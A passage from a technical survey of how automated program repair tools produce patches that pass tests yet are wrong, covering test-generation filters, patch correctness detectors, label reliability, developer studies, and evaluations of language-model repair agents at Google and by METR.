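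Yang and colleagues also connected Opad to SPR, so that SPR kept searching after each rejection. SPR alone had correctly repaired 11 bugs, and with the crash check it repaired 12. Adding the memory checks reduced this to 10, because they rejected the correct patches for two PHP bugs. The twelfth repair was therefore made with only the crash check on, while the 321 rejections include those from the memory checks. The crash check alone accounted for about 275 of them.

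The extra repair was for another libtiff bug, in which a routine meant for badly formed images also ran on some good ones. SPR's first 13 patches stopped the routine from ever running, so badly formed images crashed the program. Opad rejected all 13 patches using such images, which AFL had generated, and SPR then found the right condition for running the routine.

### Filtering patches and re-running the search

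Wu and colleagues distinguish two uses of extra tests. The first is to filter a fixed set of patches. An extra test can only remove patches from this set, and if its expected result is right, it removes only wrong ones. The second is to rerun the search with the larger suite. This also affects which patches the tool builds and how many it has time to try, so the outcome can get better or worse.

This explains how Opad could reject hundreds of patches and add only one repair. SPR returns the first patch that passes, so the tests have to reject every wrong one ahead of the correct one. Suppose they reject each wrong patch with probability r, independently of the others, and accept the correct one with probability c. If k wrong patches come first, the chance of returning the correct one is

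c × rᵏ

With r at 0.75 and c at 1, the chance of getting past 13 wrong patches is about 2%. SPR got past 13 in the libtiff case because they all shared one flaw, so an input that exposed one could expose the rest. The search space also limits the number of added repairs. It contained correct patches for only eight bugs that SPR had failed to repair, so Opad could have added at most eight repairs. A similar limit probably helps explain why GenProg produced no patches when it was rerun with stronger tests.

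Re-running a repair tool with added tests can also change its patch when none of those tests rejects the old one. The one patch that UnsatGuided turned from wrong to correct was for a numerical routine that should report an error if the product of two values is positive. The faulty version also reported an error when the product was zero. Nopol's first patch added a condition that contradicted the existing one, so the routine could never report the error. None of the pooled tests exposed this. With generated tests in the suite, Nopol returned the right condition for 21 of the 30 seeds, apparently because the added constraints happened to lead its solver to a different answer.

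Adding tests can make repair much slower. UnsatGuided runs Nopol once for every generated test. It averaged an hour or less for 28 of the 42 bugs, but 24 hours for one. In the contract study, Angelix also timed out more often with the larger suites.

Opad at first needed over 100 minutes to guide SPR to the correct libtiff patch. Yang and colleagues cut this to under ten minutes by starting with the tests that had rejected earlier patches and stopping at each patch's first failed test.

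### Fuzzing for inputs that separate the patches

Opad's inputs were often irrelevant to the bug. Yang and colleagues looked for generated tests on which the faulty program and the developers' fix behaved differently in the relevant code, and found them for only nine of the 45 bugs. For the other 36, the generated tests could not have exposed an incomplete fix even with a perfect oracle.

*Crash-Avoiding Program Repair* (Gao, Mechtaev and Roychoudhury, 2019) uses candidate patches to guide a fuzzer. Its tool, Fix2Fit, groups patches whose new expressions take the same values on every test so far. When an input splits a group, the fuzzer keeps it and tries more variations on it, assuming that similar inputs will split other groups. An ordinary fuzzer would discard that input if it reached no new code. Fix2Fit also uses sanitizers, which turn memory errors and undefined operations into crashes,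 and it drops any patch if the patched program crashes.

One example is a bug in FFmpeg, a collection of video and audio software. Before writing pixels to a buffer, the code returns an error if the remaining space is less than `width + 3`, but it should require at least `width + 4`. The failing test has exactly `width + 3` left, and 1,807 patches make it pass. One of these patches returns an error only if the space is greater than `width + 2`. It passes the test but overflows the buffer when the space is exactly `width + 2`, so an input with that much space eliminates the patch.

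Gao and colleagues ran Fix2Fit for 24 hours on each of 81 defects in six C projects. The share of plausible patches it eliminated ranged from 28% in Libarchive to 95% in Libchewing. In FFmpeg, it eliminated 61%, while AFL without Fix2Fit's guidance eliminated 52%, so ordinary fuzzing achieves most of the reduction. The difference is clearer among the remaining patches. On average, 96% of Fix2Fit's survived all the tests that the competing fuzzers had generated, compared with 85% of AFL's.

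Surviving means only that the program didn't crash. Another FFmpeg patch returns an error if the space is less than `width + 5`. It never overflows the buffer, but it refuses valid images that have exactly enough room, and Fix2Fit cannot rule it out. A patch that refused every image would survive too. Crash checks are therefore poor at catching patches that delete a feature, unless the deleted code prevented crashes, as in the libtiff case.

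### Reference programs, stated properties and questions to the user

To reject the patch with `width + 5`, Fix2Fit would need the correct output for at least one input. Gao and colleagues estimate that correct outputs for five to ten well-chosen tests would raise the reduction in candidate patches to 93%. They assumed that each correct output would leave one part of a split group and that every part was equally likely to be the right one. They didn't ask anyone for these outputs or count how many of the remaining patches were correct.

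In 2018, Mechtaev and colleagues proposed repairing a program against a reference implementation, a separate program that does the same job but may have quite different code. Their method analyses the reference symbolically to work out what it does, then synthesises a patch that makes the faulty program agree with it under stated conditions. For `larger`, any working maximum function could serve as the reference, and it would give 6 for (1, 6), the answer that EvoSuite could not supply. The patch inherits any mistakes in the reference, and most projects have no second implementation.

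Concolic program repair requires less of the user, who states a property that must always hold, such as that no write goes past the end of a buffer. Like Pex, the bug-finding tool from the contract study, the repair tool uses each run to work out inputs that would send the program down other paths, and it discards patches that violate the property as it goes. Suppose the user stated only the first half of the contract for `larger`, that the result is never smaller than either argument. Deleting the faulty line violates this property on (9, 7), and special-casing (2, 7) violates it on (1, 6). But a patch that always returned the largest possible integer would satisfy it, so the user would need to state the second half too.

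LEARN2FIX shows inputs and the program's outputs to the person who reported the bug, and asks whether each one shows the bug. From the answers, it learns to predict which other outputs are wrong, and it gives the labelled tests to a repair tool. For `larger(1, 6)`, the user would see the result 1 and answer yes. That answer would rule out the wrong assertion that EvoSuite's method produces, but it would not establish that the result should be 6.

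## Evaluations of automated patch correctness assessment

A program that decides which of a repair tool's plausible patches are correct is often called a detector. When a researcher tests a repair tool on an old bug, the detector can compare each plausible patch with the reference patch, which is the developers' own fix. An open bug has no reference patch, so the detector must judge each patch from its code or from how the program runs. A detector that does well when it has a reference patch may therefore be of no use to a developer with an open bug.

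### Tests generated from the reference patch

During repair, EvoSuite can generate wrong assertions because it copies its expected outputs from the faulty program. A researcher can instead run EvoSuite on the developers' fixed program, where it would correctly assert that `larger(1, 6)` returns 6.

DiffTGen, which Xin and Reiss published in 2017, uses EvoSuite to look for inputs on which a patch and the reference give different outputs. An oracle, usually a person, then decides whether the difference is a fault. According to Wu and colleagues, DiffTGen found tests that exposed 39 of 79 suspect patches. Nobody had yet established that all 79 were wrong, so the result doesn't mean that DiffTGen misses half of all overfitting patches.

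*Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) evaluated a simpler method, random testing with ground truth (RGT). The test generators EvoSuite and Randoop generate tests that pass on the fixed program, and RGT rejects any patch that fails one of them. A patch can fail by returning a different value, throwing an unexpected exception, or throwing the expected exception from a different function.

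"Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale" evaluated 638 patches from 14 repair tools using about 4.5 million generated tests. RGT rejected 274 of the 381 patches that earlier researchers had labelled overfitting (72%). DiffTGen rejected 143 of the same patches, partly because it compares only output values and ignores exceptions. The two methods also had different time limits, so their handling of exceptions may not explain the whole gap.

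RGT also rejected 16 of the 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. On inspection, ten of these patches were wrong and the other six were false alarms. Some of the false alarms came from generated inputs that the patched method was never meant to accept. Three arose because the developers' fix was imperfect or included an optimisation, so a correct patch could behave differently from it.

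RGT is therefore a good way to find labels that need rechecking, but it can't confirm that a patch is correct, since it missed 107 of the 381 patches labelled overfitting.

### Comparing execution traces

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, proposed PATCH-SIM, which assesses patches without a reference patch. It assumes that a correct patch barely changes how the program runs on tests that passed before, but clearly changes how it runs on tests that failed. PATCH-SIM measures the change by comparing the program's execution traces (the sequences of statements it executes) before and after the patch.

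One example is a charting method that crashed when it had no dataset. jKali's patch made the method return immediately, so it never drew anything. The tests checked only for exceptions, so the patch passed. PATCH-SIM can identify this patch as incorrect because a test that used to run the drawing code no longer does.

The existing tests don't always reveal such a change. Nopol patched another method by making a whole loop depend on a parameter called `repeat`, which happened to be true in every passing test and false in every failing one. PATCH-SIM therefore also generates new inputs. The correct outputs for these inputs are unknown, so it predicts whether each input triggers the bug by comparing its trace on the faulty program with those of the passing and failing tests. This can't work for `larger`, which has no branches and so produces the same trace for every input.

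On 139 patches from five repair tools, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of the 110 incorrect patches and kept all 29 correct ones. Wu and colleagues point out that, in the same paper, it also rejected 16 of 194 developer-written patches (8%). Developers often restructure code, which can greatly change the traces of passing tests.

A small patch can have this effect too. The numerical routine that Nopol repaired with the help of generated tests wrongly reported an error when a product was zero. The correct patch changes one comparison from `>=` to `>`. PATCH-SIM rejects it because some passing tests no longer take the error branch.

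### Invariants, code features and language models

Invalidator, published in 2023, assesses patches using invariants inferred by Daikon. It rejects a patch that breaks invariants of the developers' fixed program or keeps invariants found only in the faulty one. If the invariants are inconclusive, it uses a classifier based on the code. Nafis notes that Invalidator needs the developers' fix, so it is suited to research settings, where that fix is available.

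ODS uses only the code of a patch. It extracts 202 features, such as the kinds of variables involved and whether the patch moves code, and classifies the patch with a set of decision trees trained on labelled patches. A 2020 embedding method by Tian and colleagues gets its features from BERT, an early language model. BERT turns the code before and after the patch into lists of numbers, from which a classifier learns to separate correct from overfitting patches.

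Renaming a variable can change such a classifier's prediction, although it doesn't change what the program does. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ComPass*, tried to fix this with contrastive learning. They used 18 rules to rewrite code without changing its behaviour, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and trained BERT to produce similar vectors for versions of the same code and different vectors for unrelated code. This stage needs no labels, so they could use 485,106 pieces of code. They then trained BERT and a classifier together on labelled patches and their rewritten versions.

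ComPass correctly classified 88.35% of 2,274 patches, around six percentage points more than the best earlier method tested. Of the patches it accepted, 87.5% were correct. *CL4SE* (2026) describes what appears to be the same collection, with 1,105 correct patches and 1,169 overfitting ones. The collection includes developers' patches, added to even out the two groups, and the 87.5% figure depends heavily on that balance.

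### How rare correct patches change the result

In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) collected patches with PraPR, a repair tool that edits one line of compiled Java at a time. PraPR is fast enough to try every edit in its search space, whereas most tools stop at the first plausible patch. For one bug, it found 39 plausible patches, while 21 other tools had found seven between them. In total, PraPR found 1,988 plausible patches, of which human reviewers judged 83 correct and 1,905 overfitting.

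Suppose a detector accepts 90% of correct patches and rejects 90% of overfitting ones. In a collection with equal numbers of each, 90% of the patches the detector accepts would be correct. On the PraPR collection, it would accept about 75 of the 83 correct patches and about 190 of the 1,905 overfitting ones, so only 28% of the 265 accepted patches would be correct.

In general, let π be the share of patches that are correct, s the share of correct patches that the detector accepts, and r the share of overfitting patches that it rejects. Then

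share of accepted patches that are correct = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − r))

In the PraPR collection, the share of correct patches, π, is about 4%. For half of the accepted patches to be correct, a detector that keeps 90% of the correct ones would have to reject 96% of the overfitting ones. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a detector that rejected every patch would be right 96% of the time. A detector that keeps 90% of the correct patches and rejects 90% of the overfitting ones would still help someone reviewing the patches, since it raises the share of correct ones from 4% to 28%. But it would also discard about eight correct patches, some of which may be the only fix for a bug.

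### Detectors on a new collection of patches

*Automated Patch Correctness Assessment* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 methods on 902 patches, 248 of them correct, from 21 repair tools. Yang and colleagues compared these results with those for PraPR's patches. For both collections of patches, the table covers bugs from the same version of Defects4J. PATCH-SIM supports only some Defects4J projects.

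| Detector | 21 tools: overfitting rejected | 21 tools: correct kept | PraPR: overfitting rejected | PraPR: correct kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATCH-SIM | 249 of 641 (39%) | 186 of 237 (78%) | 210 of 493 (43%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Anti-patterns | 219 of 654 (33%) | 211 of 248 (85%) | 174 of 1,264 (14%) | 37 of 47 (79%) |
| ODS | 620 of 654 (95%) | 182 of 248 (73%) | 1,034 of 1,263 (82%) | 14 of 46 (30%) |

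ODS changed the most. On the older collection, 84% of the patches it accepted were correct. Of the 243 PraPR patches it accepted, only 14 (6%) were correct, little better than the 3.5% before filtering. Part of this drop came from the rarity of correct patches among PraPR's, and the rest came from ODS classifying them less accurately. If it had kept the same share of correct patches and rejected the same share of incorrect ones as before, about 34% of the accepted patches would have been correct.

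Yang and colleagues trace those verdicts to ODS's features. PraPR often replaces one method call with another of the same type, which leaves most of the 202 features unchanged. For one charting bug, ODS accepted 23 of PraPR's 103 patches, and only two were correct. ODS also rejected more than 40% of the developers' own patches. Tian and colleagues' embedding method had a similar problem with PraPR's patches. Only 53 of the 486 it accepted (11%) were correct.

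PATCH-SIM performed about as well as it had on the older collection, but its 70% is very uncertain because there were only ten correct patches. It rejected 65 of 175 developers' patches, or 37%, far more than the 8% in its original evaluation. The two experiments used separately generated test inputs, which may account for some of the difference. Yang and colleagues also tested two Java versions of Opad, the crash filter. Both missed more than 80% of the overfitting patches in each collection, and neither rejected any correct patches from the older one. Of the 47 correct PraPR patches, the version using Randoop's tests rejected 12, while the version using EvoSuite's rejected none.

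Some of the methods rank patches by how similar they are to the faulty code, on the theory that a correct patch changes little. Yang and colleagues measured how far down the list a developer would find the first correct patch. A random order gives a standard for judging these results, although they did not include one. If a bug has n plausible patches and K of them are correct, the first correct one in a random order is on average at position

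(n + 1) / (K + 1)

The PraPR bugs in this comparison had an average of 10.7 plausible patches and at least one correct patch each, so a random order would place the first correct patch at an average position of about 5.8 or earlier. Ranking the patches by the similarity scores from three repair tools, ssFix, CapGen and S3, placed it at positions 6.8, 7.4 and 8.2, all worse than a random order.

Overfitting patches from PraPR can be tiny edits, so similarity to the original code does not indicate correctness. Patches with the same effect can also get very different similarity scores, such as one that changes a condition to `false` and one that deletes the block the condition controls.

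Ranking patches by the probability of their code under the language model CodeT5 did better than chance, with the first correct patch at about position 4.7. However, CodeT5 may have memorised some of the developers' fixes.

### Detectors against random choice

PraPR's exhaustive search produces more wrong patches than a developer would normally face. Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, aimed for a more typical mix of correct and wrong patches. They used 819 patches that ten traditional tools had produced within eight hours per bug (129 correct) and 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model fine-tuned for repair (63 correct).

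The main comparison covered five of the six detectors tested, because the sixth crashed on about half of the first collection. The five were Invalidator, Tian and colleagues' embedding method, entropy-delta (the change in a patch's probability under a language model), FixCheck and LLM4PatchCorrect. FixCheck generates random tests and uses a language model to write their assertions. LLM4PatchCorrect gives StarCoder, a model with seven billion parameters, examples of labelled patches and uses it to classify new ones.

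On the traditional tools' patches, LLM4PatchCorrect rejected 87% of the overfitting patches but kept only 45% of the correct ones. Filtering raised the share of correct patches from 16% to 40%. Invalidator kept 92% of the correct patches but rejected only 35% of the overfitting ones, so 21% of the patches it accepted were correct. LLM4PatchCorrect had the highest accuracy at 80%, which is lower than the 84% that rejecting every patch would have achieved.

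None of the five methods reliably did better than chance on RepairLLaMA's patches, by a measure that accounts for both accepting overfitting patches and rejecting correct ones. Entropy-delta rejected only 23% of the overfitting patches, possibly because code written by a language model looks natural even when it is wrong. StarCoder and BERT are much weaker than current models, so these results don't show how well a current one would judge patches.

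Williams and colleagues also compared the detectors with a developer who reviews patches in random order. If N patches include K correct ones, the chance of finding at least one correct patch in n reviews is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n patches from N. With ten patches, two of them correct, the developer needs eight reviews to be at least 95% sure of finding one. A detector's score is the number of overfitting patches it accepts, plus one for the correct patch. If it accepts both correct patches and three wrong ones, its score is four. If it rejects every correct patch, the averages assume that the developer reviews all the patches for that bug.

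The second column of the table counts the bugs for which random review needed no more patches than the detector, out of the 45 for which the traditional tools had found a correct patch. The averages for random review use the 95% standard.

| Method | Random review at least as good | Mean reviews, traditional tools | Mean reviews, RepairLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-delta | 32 bugs (71%) | 8.5 | 3.1 |
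| LLM4PatchCorrect | 34 bugs (76%) | 10.4 | 3.1 |
| Invalidator | 37 bugs (82%) | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 38 bugs (84%) | 11.3 | 3.1 |
| FixCheck | 43 bugs (96%) | 11.3 | 3.0 |
| Random review | | 9.0 | 2.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, random selection "outperforms" the detectors in 71% to 96% of cases, but these figures include ties. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so the first patch picked at random was always correct and no detector could do better. Of the other 29 bugs, entropy-delta needed fewer reviews than random selection for 13, the same number for seven, and more for nine.

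The scoring also favors random review over the detectors. A detector's score assumes that the developer reads every wrong patch it accepted before reaching a correct one, while the score for random review is the number of patches the developer must read for a 95% chance of finding a correct one. One charting bug had eight correct patches and 21 overfitting ones. A detector that accepted all 29 would be no better or worse for the developer than no detector, but it would score 22, compared with eight for random review. This mostly affects detectors that accept too many patches, such as Invalidator.

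The two methods trained on or prompted with labelled patches mainly fail by discarding correct fixes. LLM4PatchCorrect rejected every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs, and Tian and colleagues' method did so for 29. A developer who trusted either method would have concluded that those bugs had no correct patch.

The comparison therefore shows that the detectors save little work, though they may still provide useful information. There is often little work to save because, for more than half of the bugs in each collection, reading at most three random patches gave an 85% chance of finding a correct one. Invalidator took about three minutes per patch on the traditional tools' output, and a developer might be able to read a short patch in that time.

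### Filtering and the number of bugs repaired

A detector's effect on repair also depends on which correct patches it rejects. Rejecting the only correct patch for a bug prevents the repair, while rejecting one of several may have no effect. A detector can also enable a repair by removing a wrong patch that the tool had ranked first.

Wu and colleagues evaluated a newer filter, PRISM, on patches from ten repair tools. Without a filter, the top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases, counting the same bug separately for each tool. Filtering with PATCH-SIM reduced this to 127, even though PATCH-SIM rejects many wrong patches. PRISM raised the number from 176 to 185 and cut the number of patches a developer would have to inspect from 609 to 537. These gains of 5% and 12% are modest, but they show that a filter can remove wrong patches without reducing the number of correct repairs.

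### Errors in the labels

All these evaluations treat somebody's labels as ground truth. Ye and colleagues describe one patch that three repair tools produced for the same charting bug. The first tool's developers had labeled it correct, the second's overfitting, and the third's unknown. Independent developers had also judged it overfitting. After discussing it by email with Ye and colleagues, the developers of the second and third tools agreed that it was correct.

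Labeling errors matter more when correct patches are rare. If 1% of the 1,905 overfitting labels in the PraPR collection were wrong, there would be 19 more correct patches, an increase of almost a quarter. A detector that accepted those 19 would be right, but the evaluation would count each acceptance as a mistake.

Labels can also be guesses. In the RepairLLaMA collection that Williams and colleagues used, 79 patches were labelled "overfitting" only because the reviewers stopped once they had found a correct patch for the same bug. Nafis recalculated the results with those 79 labels treated as unknown and found that, whatever the true labels were, random review still did at least as well as each detector on at least 86% of the bugs with a correct patch. But all ten differences in balanced accuracy between pairs of detectors were uncertain. The largest was about 10 percentage points in favour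 of LLM4PatchCorrect over Tian and colleagues' method, and the true difference could be anywhere from −11 to 42 points.

The labels also depend on the standard for correctness. Nafis and a second annotator rechecked 60 human verdicts under the rule that a patch must behave exactly like the developers' fix on every input. They rejected 13 of the 30 patches that earlier reviewers had accepted. Several of the rejected patches differed from the fix only in the wording of an error message or the order of operations in a decimal calculation.

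Archived test results can also be wrong. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix word for word, and such a copy should pass the tests if the whole fix lies inside the method that the model rewrote. Nafis found that 201 of 1,871 such copies (11%) in RepairLLaMA's archive of Defects4J results were recorded as failing. Nafis then re-ran 80 recorded failures of exact or near-exact copies. Of the 71 that gave a clear result, 68 passed.

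The errors affected some models more than others. On the 51 bugs for which both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had reproduced the fix, the archive recorded 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failing but only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. It listed most of those failing GPT-4 copies as not compiling. Other GPT-4 outputs for the same bug usually did compile, so a broken build of the whole program can't explain the failures.

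Most of the archive's other failures were real. Nafis re-ran 160 of them from the five model configurations with the most failed copies, and 147 of the 152 that gave a clear result failed again. But a detector assesses only patches recorded as passing the tests, so a correct patch wrongly recorded as failing is left out. The collection therefore contains too few correct patches, especially from the models whose results the harness recorded least reliably.

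## Developer judgements and industrial deployments

Many of the correctness labels used to test detectors come from researchers who built one of the repair tools. They know the patches well, but they also benefit when more patches are counted as correct. Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, checked such labels by asking 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches from eight tools, including GenProg, Kali, Nopol and Angelix.

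### Agreement between developers

The 35 judges had an average of 3.5 years' experience and had not worked on the programs. Five of them judged each patch, using the reference patch, the source code and the failing tests. Each judge answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two patches were semantically equivalent, meaning that they affect the program's behaviour in the same way.

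All five judges agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62%), judging 95 incorrect and 23 correct. For another 37, at least one judge didn't know whether the patch was correct and all the others said it was incorrect. A majority agreed on 187. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.69 between pairs of judges. Le and colleagues consider this agreement as good as that in other widely used reference collections.

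Some of the disagreement came from carelessness. Le and colleagues asked 11 judges to look again at a patch on which they had disagreed with the majority, without telling them that they had disagreed. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer. Of the other three, one was unsure about a complicated expression, one pointed to a small difference that others might ignore, and one thought the two patches had similar intentions. The last two cases depend on how much two patches can differ and still count as equivalent, as did several of the verdicts that Nafis overturned.

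The table compares the majority's answers with the labels that three groups of tool builders had published earlier.

| Tool builders' label | Majority said correct | Majority said incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 33 | 10 |
| Incorrect | 2 | 133 |
| Unknown | 0 | 9 |

The two sets of labels match for 166 of the 187 patches (89%), mostly because so many patches were clearly wrong. The judges confirmed 133 of the 135 "incorrect" labels but rejected 10 of the 43 "correct" ones (23%). This rejection rate matters more than the overall agreement, because researchers usually compare tools by how many correct patches they produce. The ten errors don't prove favouritism, since each group had also labelled its competitors' patches. Some of the labels came from the Java audit, where generated tests also revealed mistakes.

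A check with students gave a more favourable result. For *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019), 27 undergraduates judged 174 patches that tool builders had called correct, with three students judging each patch. They agreed unanimously on 153 patches and judged only two of those incorrect. The professionals rejected 6 of 29 by the same standard of unanimity. The gap may exist because the patches came from different collections. But students who approved every patch would have produced almost the same result, because nearly all the patches they received were supposed to be correct.

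Le and colleagues also tried to expose the wrong patches with tests generated from the developers' fixes. Of the 152 patches that the majority judged incorrect, DiffTGen exposed 27 and Randoop 31. Together they exposed 51, or about a third. A person comparing two patches can notice a missing condition without finding an input that triggers the fault. The tests were still useful, because they raised no false alarms by the majority's standard and exposed four patches that the tool builders had labelled correct or unknown.

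### Studies of understanding and debugging

The judges could compare the patches with the reference patch. In earlier studies, people worked with patches without a reference patch, but participants in the first of these studies were not asked whether the patches were correct.

Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012), in *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, tested how well people understood code patched by GenProg or a human developer. Participants read 50-line extracts and answered questions such as what value a variable would have at a certain line. After excluding participants with low scores, Fry and colleagues analysed the answers of the remaining 102. Some of the GenProg patches had automatically generated comments describing the change, and the human patches came with any messages their developers had written.

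The kind of patch made no significant difference to how accurately people answered. Compared with the original faulty code, people took 10.6% less time to answer correctly when they read GenProg patches with comments, and 20.9% more time when they read human patches that the projects had kept. Fry and colleagues concluded that documented machine patches could be at least as easy to maintain as human ones. They did not examine correctness further, because all the patches had passed the available tests.

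Qi and colleagues, who later found most of GenProg's patches to be wrong, objected that code may be easier to follow because a feature is missing. They also questioned the relevance of a human study that did not expose obvious errors. The first objection is serious, since a wrong patch has little value even if it is easy to maintain. The second is less fair to the participants, who saw only an extract, could not run it, and were answering questions about what the code did, not what it should do.

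Fry and colleagues introduce their study with an example of the problem. A PHP function for comparing two strings checked only as many characters as the shorter one had, so it treated "abc" and "abcde" as equal. The developers removed the three lines responsible. GenProg instead changed a function that trims unwanted characters, such as spaces, from the end of a string. The original function removed all of these characters, but the patched one always shortens the string by exactly one character, so a string with three trailing spaces would keep two of them.

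Fry and colleagues call the two patches functionally equivalent because both passed the bug's test and the rest of PHP's test suite. The GenProg patch may not have passed all of these tests, since GenProg's harness misread many PHP results. Participants were about 6% more accurate in answering questions about this patch, with its comments, than about the original code.

*Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (Tao, Kim and colleagues, 2014) measured the correctness of the fixes that people wrote after seeing a generated patch. The 95 participants were graduate students, software engineers and online workers, and the bugs were five real Java bugs. For each bug, a participant received either the name of the faulty method or one of two generated patches. Both patches passed all the tests, but people in an earlier survey had found one more acceptable than the other.

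| Help given | Fixes submitted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the faulty method | 109 | 52 (48%) |
| More acceptable patch | 116 | 82 (71%) |
| Less acceptable patch | 112 | 37 (33%) |

A good patch helped most with the hardest bug. Of the participants who saw a good patch for that bug, 70% fixed it correctly, and no other participant did. A poor patch seemed to be worse than no patch, but the difference was not statistically significant after Tao and colleagues accounted for the bug and the participant's experience. Neither kind of patch significantly changed how long participants took.

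Participants seem to have been more wary of an obvious deletion. For one bug, the poor patch deleted everything inside a loop, and participants who saw it did no worse than those who saw only the method's name. Tao and colleagues suggest that the patch looked too simple to trust. The study covered only five bugs, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a wrong patch may do more harm if it looks like a real repair.

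Judging the submitted fixes was also difficult. The three evaluators at first agreed on only 283 of the 337, mostly because they had misunderstood what some of the fixes did. After discussing these misunderstandings and judging the fixes again, they agreed on 326.

### Repair tools at Facebook and Google

Companies that use repair tools can require engineers to approve each patch before it reaches users. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* describes this process for SapFix, a repair tool that works with the company's automated testing tool, Sapienz. Engineers had accepted some of SapFix's patches, which then went into production. About three-quarters of Sapienz's bug reports led to fixes, but developers made those fixes, so this is not an acceptance rate for SapFix. Accepted patches alone can't show how often a tool is wrong, because reviewers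 have already removed the patches they recognised as bad.

Rondon, Wei and colleagues at Google published figures for both plausible and correct patches in *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025). They tested an agent called Passerine on 178 bugs that the company had already fixed. Passerine used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 language model, to search the code, edit files and run tests, and it made 20 separate attempts at each bug.

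People had reported 78 of the bugs, and automatic tools had reported the other 100. Of those 100, 50 came from sanitizers, which detect problems such as memory errors, and 50 came from a tool that finds tests whose results depend on the order in which they run. Rondon and colleagues called a patch valid if they judged it semantically equivalent to the original fix. The table counts bugs with at least one patch of each kind.

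| Source of the report | Bugs | With a plausible patch | With a valid patch | Valid as a share of plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitizers | 50 | 39 (78%) | 31 (62%) | 79% |
| Test-order tool | 50 | 34 (68%) | 12 (24%) | 35% |
| People | 78 | 20 (26%) | 14 (18%) | 70% |

Of all the machine-reported bugs, 73% had a plausible patch and 43% had a valid one. Most of this gap comes from the test-order bugs. Each of those reports gives one order in which a test fails, and a patch counted as plausible if it made the test pass in that order, even if the test could still fail in another. Rondon and colleagues suggest running more orders to catch such patches.

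They describe the gap for human-reported bugs as small and credit the tests, which the developers had written for the original fix and Passerine could not see. The gap is only 8 percentage points, compared with 16 for the sanitizer bugs, but largely because Passerine found plausible patches for so few of the human-reported bugs. Among bugs with a plausible patch, the share that also had a valid one was slightly lower for human-reported bugs than for sanitizer bugs.

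These rates don't show how many patches Google's engineers would accept. A bug counts as fixed if any of the 20 attempts was valid, and an engineer would still have to find that attempt among the others. Rondon and colleagues also excluded bugs whose fixes were 150 lines or longer and bugs whose reports included screenshots.

### Reviews by project maintainers

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes closer to ordinary code review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified as pull requests, proposed changes that a maintainer can merge or send back. Five models had written the patches, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main comparison uses only patches that had passed the benchmark's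 tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, without being told who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. Many of the rejections were probably over details, since the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average. They also had to review without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request.

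METR divided each model's score by the 68% baseline, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge for 34% of issues gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and the unadjusted ones were 35 points below. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

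Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection:

- *Core functionality:* the patch does not resolve the issue, or has bugs.
- *Breaks other code:* the patch damages something unrelated to the issue.
- *Code quality:* the patch is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two involve wrong behaviour. A patch rejected for code quality may still fix the issue exactly as requested, so "roughly half" is not an overfitting rate. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found faulty core functionality in more of its passing patches. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would previously have failed the tests passed and had only quality problems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

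Quality problems may be easier to fix than wrong behaviour. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors can usually revise a patch after review. METR expects that better prompting could resolve many of these problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. All five models are more than a year old, so current models may perform differently.

The gap between test results and maintainers' judgements also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had one maintainer reviewing patches, so the pytest figure may reflect a strict reviewer rather than weaker tests or worse patches.

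Tests can also reject good patches. METR had maintainers review 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and for one issue the tests had rejected a valid patch. This suggests that such errors are uncommon in SWE-bench Verified, although METR did not choose the 31 patches at random.

### Faults in merged patches

Maintainers also accept faulty patches. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) tracked 6,774 merged pull requests from coding agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds that a merged change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. When merged, the changes that later needed fixes looked much like the others. The number of commits (separate saved edits) in the pull request was the clearest warning sign.

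The higher odds may not be entirely due to worse code. The same agent supplied 69.6% of the later fixes to agents' work, and developers may request more small corrections when an agent can make them easily. However, a count of later fixes misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

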